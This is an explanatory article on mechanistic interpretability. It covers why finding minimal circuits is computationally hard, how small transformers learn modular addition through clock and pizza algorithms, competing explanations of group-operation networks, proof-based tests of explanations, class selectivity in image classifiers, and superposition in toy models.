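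### Approximate and partial answers

Adolfi and colleagues show that, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can always find a circuit that is even within a fixed number of units, d, of the smallest one. They prove this by joining d + 1 copies of a network into a larger one. If the method's answer for the larger network has at most d surplus units, at least one copy has none and so contains an exact solution to the original problem.

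They also rule out methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, with polynomial running time at each level of precision. The remaining three senses cover methods that are always fast and wrong in only a small number of cases, always fast and right with high probability, or always right and fast with high probability. None of the five senses covers methods that always find a circuit within some fixed factor of the smallest, such as twice its size, so the results do not rule out useful approximations of that kind.

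The search can be unmanageable even if the circuit is small. To find a sufficient circuit of two units among 10,000, a computer has to check about 50 million pairs, which is easy. For five units, there are about 8 × 10^17 combinations. If the problem were fixed-parameter tractable, a larger circuit would multiply the running time by some factor without raising the power of n, the size of the network. Adolfi and colleagues prove, under an assumption discussed below, that finding sufficient circuits is not fixed-parameter tractable, even if the search is restricted to shallow networks or to networks with small weights.

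Researchers can quickly find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, the last entry in the table. It is sufficient, and they know at least one unit whose removal breaks it, but it may contain any number of unnecessary units. One way to find it is to put all the units in some order and silence progressively more of them. The behaviour occurs with none silenced and fails with all silenced, so at some point in the order, silencing one more unit must stop it. Researchers can find that unit by repeatedly halving the stretch that contains it. Ramaswamy estimates that about 40 experiments would be enough for a brain with a hundred billion nerve cells.

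Suppose the search tries silencing the units of the four-unit network in the order h1, p, h2, q. Silencing h1 leaves all four outputs correct, but silencing p as well does not. The result is a circuit of p, q and h2, which is known to break if p is removed. The search doesn't reveal that h2 is unnecessary. According to Adolfi and colleagues, a widely used automated method, which removes components one at a time if the effect is small, is suited to finding circuits of this sort. They argue that this is why the method sometimes gives interesting results but often leaves in unnecessary parts.

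### What each result assumes

All these hardness results depend on assumptions, some stronger than others. Assuming only that P and NP are different, no polynomial-time method can always find the smallest sufficient circuit, stay within a fixed number of units of its size, or get arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. The results about chance and rare failure need further conjectures, which Adolfi and colleagues describe as strongly believed or established.

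*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) studies nerve circuits that contain loops, so that a cell's state can depend on its own earlier state. It raises Ramaswamy's result from NP-hardness to PSPACE-hardness. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because PSPACE contains all of NP, PSPACE-hard problems could remain intractable even if P and NP turned out to be the same.

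The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption in this area, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for this problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n·log log n/√(log n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation within days.

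P versus NP remains open, because the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time. It also doesn't speed up every problem in NP, since translating a problem into 3-SAT can greatly increase the number of variables. The NP-hardness results on circuits are therefore unaffected. A result that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis has lost its support, but, as Computational Complexity points out, it may still be true for other reasons.

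The results on small circuits and shallow networks assume that the classes FPT and W[1] differ, which means, in effect, that no algorithm of the favourable kind described above can find cliques of size k. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a reason to believe this, because it implied that the classes differ. That reason is gone now that the hypothesis has been refuted, but the refutation doesn't show that the classes are the same.

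The refutation matters most for Ramaswamy's strongest claim, that answering his questions takes exponentially many experiments unless P equals NP. This doesn't follow from P and NP being different, which implies only that the number of experiments grows faster than any polynomial. It could still grow much more slowly than 2^n, for example as 2^√n. For a worm with 302 nerve cells, 2^n is about 10^91, while 2^√n is only about 170,000. Proving an exponential lower bound requires a stronger assumption, and the standard choice, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, can no longer be used.

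The refutation is also a reminder that these assumptions rest partly on people's failure to find fast algorithms. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a list, written two years earlier, of reasons to believe that P and NP differ. One is that many people have tried and failed to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The post already described another reason as more compelling, which is that a fast algorithm for one of these problems would give fast algorithms for all of NP. The argument based on failed attempts looks weaker now that AI systems have found an algorithm that researchers had widely assumed to be impossible.

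None of this makes circuits easier to find in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

### Why hard in the worst case need not mean hard for trained networks

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst case. It shows that, if P and NP differ, no fast method works for every network, including those built to be difficult. The clique proof uses networks whose weights encode a puzzle about acquaintances. Training on photographs or text might never produce networks like these, so a fast method could fail on all of them yet work on every network that people want to understand.

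The result about methods that fail in only a small number of cases implies that any fast method must fail on many networks, but not that trained networks are among them.

3-SAT is NP-complete, which makes it hard in the worst case, but existing programs solve many practical examples well. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the search for a circuit on known inputs into a problem of this type and solve it with those programs. By 2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* offered automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

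Ramaswamy is more pessimistic. The nerve circuits in his proofs look rather simple, so he expects circuits with more complex functions to be at least as hard to understand. That is plausible but doesn't follow, because the microprocessor performs far more complex functions than a small tangled network, yet is easier to explain because it is divided into modules. He also observes that most animals have more nerve cells than seconds to live, so even at one experiment a second, there isn't time to do one on every cell. This limit is serious for biologists, but researchers can copy an artificial network and experiment on many copies at once.

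Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree with one another, and the circuits they find often contain unnecessary parts or fail to match the network. The failures to match count against these methods, but the disagreements are harder to interpret, because two methods that find different circuits could both be right, as with the two pairs in the four-unit network. To settle the question, researchers would need to find out what structure training produces. Adolfi and colleagues recommend this as a basis for designing better algorithms.

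## A small network that learned to add on a clock face

Researchers have found out in unusual detail what structure training produces for one family of tasks. The best-known of these tasks is modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, which is 12 for a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on addition with a modulus of 113 and worked out the algorithm it had learned.

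The network is a transformer, the type that language models use. Its input consists of a, b and an equals sign. It turns each of these symbols into a list of 128 numbers, called the symbol's embedding. An attention layer then carries information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, computing from the input how much to carry from each. The result passes through a hidden layer of 512 units. The output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

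This network has more than 200,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the one ARC got stuck on. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

### Adding angles

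Each number on a clock face has an angle, and adding numbers means adding their angles, because full turns make no difference. The network does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, going from one number to the next adds k/113 of a full circle to the angle, so the number a has the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113.

The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of w·a and w·b. The attention layer and the hidden layer combine them according to two standard identities:

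cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output weights then compare the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when c is the right answer. The network adds these cosines over all its frequencies to get the score of c.

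On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which puts it at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The score of c is cos(2πk(14−c)/12). With k = 1 alone, 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a small error could give one of them the highest score. With k = 5, each hour turns the angle by 150 degrees, which puts 1 and 3 far from 2 on the circle but brings 7 and 9 close to it.

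| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 and 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The two frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, and these scores partly cancel when the network adds them. The right answer now gets 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1. With a modulus of 113 the problem is worse, because any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The trained network relied on five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would get 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

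The task does not favor these five frequencies over others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that in a simpler two-layer network, the random starting weights determine which frequencies the network learns.

### The evidence from weights and ablations

The embedding could have used 56 frequencies, but it used only six substantially, and the later layers made significant use of five. In the hidden layer, 433 of the 512 units closely followed a formula with a single frequency. The network produces over 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounts for 95% of the variance in those scores.

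Nanda and colleagues ran their ablations on frequencies instead of units, since dozens of units may share a frequency. They split the table of scores into waves and set chosen waves to zero. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. Keeping only the waves at the five key frequencies cut the already tiny loss by 70%.

They also removed the ten combinations of hidden-layer activations that the output weights use as sines and cosines. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the activations of the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. These are strong results because the explanation specified in advance which parts of the activations should matter and which should not.

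The explanation also accounts for the delay in training. Nanda and colleagues tested copies of the network from different stages of training, first with only the five frequencies and then without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the calculation with angles gradually took over from memorised answers, although performance on new pairs barely changed. Training also included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. Once the new calculation was in place, weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

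*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says the most complete demonstration of such measures in a controlled setting comes from grokking. It also notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

### The clock and the pizza

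Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and found that some of them used a different algorithm. In one of these, they had fixed the attention layer to always give a and b equal weight. The clock algorithm needs to multiply cosines and sines, which attention helps with. This network instead averaged the two points on the circle.

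The average of two points is their midpoint, which usually lies inside the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is at 210 degrees, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 is opposite it, at 30 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, the position of 2. The lines for the different answers divide the circle into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm. Its score has an extra factor, equal to the midpoint's distance from the centre:

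score of c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 4 have the same midpoint as 11 and 5, the centre, although the first pair adds to 2 and the second to 4. A pizza at one frequency therefore fails for certain differences between a and b, whereas a clock doesn't.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing each network's embedding to a single circle. The network with fixed attention was then right only 32.8% of the time, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers being added. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on that difference. For each of the fixed-attention network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%.

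Zhong and colleagues could move from one algorithm to the other by varying the strength of attention and the width of the network, and some networks may combine both. Many used neither in a recognisable form. About 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met the criterion for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. The clock is a well-supported explanation of the network in which Nanda and colleagues found it, but another network trained on the same sums may work differently.

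### Inside the hidden layer

Both accounts described what enters the hidden layer and what leaves it, but not how the units turn one into the other. For the pizza algorithm, Zhong and colleagues had checked the result by running every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the units do this in networks with fixed attention.

In these networks the hidden layer has to double an angle. The midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, s = w(a+b)/2, and the output needs the whole angle. No single unit can do this. Each unit has its own shift φ and is active only when s + φ falls in one half of the circle. Its output weights have a shift of almost exactly 2φ. If there were infinitely many units, with shifts spread evenly round the circle, their combined output would be an integral with a simple value:

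∫ max(0, cos(s+φ)) · cos(wc+2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

The real layer approximates this integral by adding up rectangles, one per unit, as students do when they first learn to estimate the area under a curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the total was within 3% to 5% of the exact value. This explanation requires each unit's input and output weights to have the same main frequency, which was true of every unit in 100 of the 151 networks they trained.

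They also found that the pizza formula was incomplete. It explained 86% of the variance in their main network's scores, while the clock formula explained 98%, even though the network was supposed to use the pizza method. This was because most units also carried a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which raises the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind but considered them minor, since their network was right 99.7% of the time without them. Accuracy alone was a poor guide to their importance, because a part can change the scores substantially without changing which answer scores highest.

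In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single, more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. On a clock, for example, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4, and 2 is the only hour with both remainders. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller divisors to use in this way, so each unit is instead active for a set of answers close together on the circle at its frequency. Each set includes many wrong answers, but the right answer is the one that the sets from different frequencies have in common.

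This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove a formula for this number when the frequencies are chosen at random. With a modulus of 113, six frequencies have at least a 95% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 10% over every other answer. With a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. In trained clocks, pizzas and plain layered networks, the number of frequencies grew slowly with the modulus, as predicted.

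The general algorithm explains what the two kinds of network have in common, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that a common measure can't tell the two apart. In artificial examples, each kind's set of waves explains 81% of the variance in the other. Measuring how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between a and b does separate them, and by that measure all the networks in the experiment were clocks.

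### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks trained on several groups and focused most on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must give the result of doing one after the other.

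Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. Mathematicians call this way of assigning matrices a representation if multiplying two of them always gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which makes the clock a special case. In the main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing everything else from the scores did not increase the loss.

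In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Almost every unit seemed to track a simpler fact, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place 5.

A unit can do this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place where the first rearrangement puts the object and subtracts the value of the place from which the second rearrangement fills place 5. The difference is zero only if these are the same place, which means that the object ends up in place 5. Since the unit also turns negative differences into zero, another unit with the signs reversed has to detect those cases.

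Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one rearrangement's contribution, which stops the values from cancelling properly, reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. Changing the units so that negative totals became positive instead of zero reduced the loss, as expected if the units distinguish zero from everything else. The researchers argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their explanation equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest. The observations of the tiny logic networks also fitted more than one explanation.

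Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each side had described individual units correctly but had missed how the units work together. The matrices in the first account shuffle a small set of arrows, for example five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. Following the arrows gives the same information as following the objects. A complete circuit has at least one unit for every pair of arrows, so five arrows need 25 units. This explains why networks in the earlier results often learned one representation but rarely learned another with matrices of the same size. The rarer one needs at least ten arrows, and therefore at least 100 units.

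Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions on a network that the second account could not describe, and the results supported the same conclusion as before. Passing such a test was only weak evidence for an explanation, although failing it would have been strong evidence against one.

### Proof as a test

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test: using an explanation to prove that a trained network achieves at least a certain accuracy over all possible inputs. Running the network on every input also proves this, but requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof whose guarantee is still close to the true accuracy.

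They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Attention in these networks gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, wherever the two appear in the sequence. The network then copies the number with the most weight. Because order hardly matters, a proof can cover all 16.8 million sequences by checking only those with at most three different numbers. Proofs that use more of the explanation are shorter still.

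| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because the weights in a trained network always differ a little from the explanation, and a proof has to assume that these differences do as much damage as possible. In practice the differences may largely cancel, but the worst case grows quickly over several parts of a network. Gross and colleagues see this as a key obstacle to using the method.

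*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that such proofs measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, however researchers arrived at it. A computer can therefore check length, one of the general criteria for understanding. Yip and colleagues applied the test to their integral. Without running every input, they could prove that the relative error was at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 0.03 to 0.05. The proof shows that their explanation captures something real, but also that they don't fully understand why the rectangles' errors cancel so well.

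For the networks that combine rearrangements, the test found gaps that earlier checks had missed. Wu and colleagues trained 100 of these networks and used their explanation to write a proof that took about a third as long as running every input. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Many of that half departed from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the required pairs of arrows. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, even though all 100 fitted both of the older descriptions of individual units.

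A failed proof does not refute an explanation. When Wu and colleagues turned the account by Stander and colleagues into a proof, they got a guarantee of 0% for every network, although much of the account's description of the units is correct. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

### How much the mathematics helped

The algorithm has since turned up in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same waves and identities in a network that generates images, with a picture standing for each number. *Assign and Add* (2026) finds a familiar modular-addition circuit inside a network trained on a larger arithmetic task. These results show that the explanation is useful beyond the original network, but the researchers already knew what to look for,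 and a commercial language model has to learn addition alongside everything else.

Stander and colleagues list the advantages they had over anyone studying a network in practical use. The network was small, they could run every possible input, and mathematicians had studied the task thoroughly and developed the tools for analysing it. The work was still difficult, and the circuits surprised them. For modular addition, the explanation of a hidden layer came nearly two years after the clock, and it applies only to networks with fixed attention. ARC's task of finding the second-largest number has no comparable theory, which may be one reason its far smaller network was harder to explain.

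Researchers had trained transformers on modular multiplication and reported that, unlike in addition, the networks used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses such a network with a different set of waves, based on the fact that multiplication becomes addition when numbers are written as powers of the same number. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If the waves follow the exponents instead of the numbers, the network's calculation again looks like a clock. Researchers needed the right mathematics as well as access to every weight to find this pattern, because it is hard to see when the numbers are in their usual order.

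## Image classifiers with units that respond to unrelated things

Mathematicians understood modular addition before any network learned it, but nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a photograph show a cat. Researchers who study image classifiers have therefore mostly started from the units. They find out which images make a unit respond, give the unit a name such as "dog head" or "curve", and try to explain the network in terms of the named units. This approach works only if most units have a clear meaning and the network relies on the units that do.

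Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. Each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its activation is a map of where it detected its pattern. Ablating the unit means setting the whole map to zero.

### Selective units and important units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared how selective each unit is with how much the network needs it. They measured selectivity by class, meaning the category that the network has to assign to an image:

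selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and r is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

They then ablated units one at a time and measured each unit's importance by how much the loss rose on images the network had not trained on. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity and importance had a correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Almost all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,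 ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating others.

Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with a measure that also counts information about several classes at once, and the results were similar. They also found that batch normalisation, a standard training aid that rescales activations, made units less selective but increased the information each one carried about the classes. They concluded that highly selective units might harm performance, and that focusing on them might mislead researchers. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for simpler features, such as edges or textures.

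Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of scene and found a unit that responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, losing 23 points on one of them changes overall accuracy by just 0.06 points, so a large loss on a few classes can easily go unnoticed in the average.

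The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half of the units in its layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Almost any change to a network will, by chance, badly lower accuracy on one class out of 365, so Zhou and colleagues made a comparison. They replaced the units with random mixtures of all the units in the layer, without losing information, and removed one mixture at a time. Removing a real unit did more damage to particular classes than removing a random mixture.

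Ablating more selective units also tended to cause larger accuracy losses in the worst-affected class. Barrett and colleagues describe this relationship as significant but fairly weak, with a correlation of about −0.22 (negative because a loss counts as a negative change in accuracy). Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class an ablation would hurt most, using only the unit's selectivity for each class. They were right for 38% of the units in networks held out for testing, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

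Single ablations can miss a part that has a backup, as in the four-unit logic network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raise a further problem, which is that ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to depend on it. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. They therefore controlled selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

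loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

When α is negative, selective units increase the loss, so training makes the units less selective. A positive α has the opposite effect.

Leavitt and Morcos raised the accuracy of one network by more than 2% by reducing selectivity. In another, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20, to almost zero, with a loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also searched for highly selective combinations of units, in case the networks were spreading each selective signal over several units, and found that these combinations had become less selective too.

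Selectivity may still help a network learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class-selective units matter during the first passes through the training data, a period Leavitt and Morcos had mostly not examined separately.

The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. A unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy and a slightly better predictor of its effect on a single class, and selectivity is mostly unnecessary in a fully trained network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes more broadly that class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring" for anyone trying to understand a network.

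That conclusion is about classes, but a unit can have a clear meaning without preferring any class. A curve detector responds to curves in pictures of cats, cars and teapots alike, so its class selectivity is low. Yet InceptionV1's curve detectors are among the best-understood units in any image classifier, and researchers have rebuilt them by hand. The networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained to have almost no class selectivity could still contain units that detect curves, wheels or fur. To find out whether most units have a clear meaning, researchers had to look at what the units respond to.

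### Cat faces and car fronts

One way to do this is to have a computer draw the image a unit responds to most. The program starts from random pixels and computes how a slight change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It then adjusts all the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats these steps many times. This is the same procedure as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Researchers call the result a feature visualisation and usually compare it with the photographs that activate the unit most.

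In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used such methods to argue that researchers could reverse-engineer InceptionV1 unit by unit. Many units had simple explanations, even when they looked mysterious at first. Others responded to several seemingly unrelated inputs, and *Zoom In* called these units polysemantic neurons. The best-known example, unit 55 in layer 4e, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

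*What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer by the educational website AISafety.info, describes how to test whether a unit that responds to cats and cars is detecting some overlooked property they share. If the unit detects sleekness, for example, it should also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to the explainer, researchers ran experiments of this kind on similar units and found that they responded only to cats and cars.

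*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to show how such mixtures arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread into a group of units that mostly detect dogs. The researchers suggested that the network was storing "car" across the dog units to save space, and would separate it again later. They called this superposition. If a network stores information this way, a unit's meaning can't be read from the unit alone, because each unit carries parts of several features that are each spread over several units.

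Polysemantic units can arise without superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several other causes, the simplest of which needs only two units. Suppose that "cat" sets both units to 1, while "car" sets the first to 1 and the second to −1. Both units respond to cats and to cars because the features don't line up with individual units. This isn't superposition, since there are only two features for two units, and adding or subtracting the activations recovers each feature exactly.

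### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to know whether a network would really learn to store more features than it has units. Their toy model takes a list of feature values x, squeezes it into a smaller number of units and then tries to recover the original list:

h = W·x

output = ReLU(Wᵀ·W·x + b)

ReLU is the function max(0, s). W is a table of weights with one column per feature. Each column is its feature's direction, meaning the activations that feature produces in the units. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the activations by Wᵀ reads each feature back by measuring how far they point in that feature's direction. The loss is the squared difference between the output and x, weighted by each feature's importance.

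Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each direction has length 1, so a feature contributes its full value when the network reads it back. Any two of the directions have an overlap of −0.5, so an active feature also subtracts half its value from each of the other two. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. With b = 0, the model gives these results:

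| Input x | Activations h | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the output is exactly right because ReLU sets the negative interference to zero. When two features are equally active, each is output at half its strength. If one is much weaker than the other, the weaker one disappears, and if all three are equally active, they cancel out. The first unit responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither unit has a single meaning, even though the network can recover any feature that appears alone.

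Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features appear together. Suppose that all three are equally important, and that each independently has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. The alternative is to give two features a unit each and leave out the third, for which the network always outputs the average value, p. The first two are then always right, and the expected squared error for the third is:

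p(1 − p)

With all three at 120 degrees, there is no error when at most one is active. When exactly two are active, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), both are off by 0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5. When all three are active, which has probability p³, each is off by 1, for a total of 3. The expected error is:

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

| Chance that a feature is active | Error with one feature left out | Error with all three at 120 degrees |
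|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

A network that leaves out a feature makes an error whenever that feature appears, so its average error shrinks in proportion to p as features become rarer. When features share units, errors occur only if features coincide, and the average error shrinks in proportion to p². When p is 1 in 100, sharing gives an error about 65 times smaller. Elhage and colleagues argue that real features are usually rare, since most positions in a photograph don't contain a dog's head and most words in a text have nothing to do with any particular person.

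The trained toy models behaved as this calculation suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two units to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the model stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

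Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so the interference between them is positive and ReLU alone can't remove it. A negative bias b pushes small positive values below zero, but it also weakens the real signal somewhat. Larger networks can hold far more of these arrangements, because a layer of n units has at most n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

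A linear model without ReLU never stored more features than it had units. In the 120-degree example, it would output −0.5 for each of the two absent features whenever the third appeared.

The toy model proves that superposition can happen and gives a reason for it. It doesn't show that InceptionV1 or any other real network uses superposition, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results would generalise. They chose the features themselves and, in the basic experiments, made them independent. Nobody has a list of the features in a real classifier, and many of them are related. A network with too few units could merge "tabby cat" and "Siamese cat" into "cat", but it couldn't merge independent features this way. When Elhage and colleagues tried correlated features, models with too few units sometimes merged them.

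Other assumptions give the opposite prediction. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that the best arrangement gives each unit a single meaning in a model where activations can't be negative and high activity is penalized for the energy it uses. Whittington and Dorrell use similar limits to explain why nerve cells might have informative tuning curves. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether each unit of a trained image classifier should have a single meaning.

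### The second look at InceptionV1

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread both the cat-and-car unit and the car circuit. He describes the essay as informal and its main claim as a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models.

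He now explains the cat-and-car unit as a detector of V shapes. Gao Yunyi (2026), in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!"), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, writes that foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats all activate the unit. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

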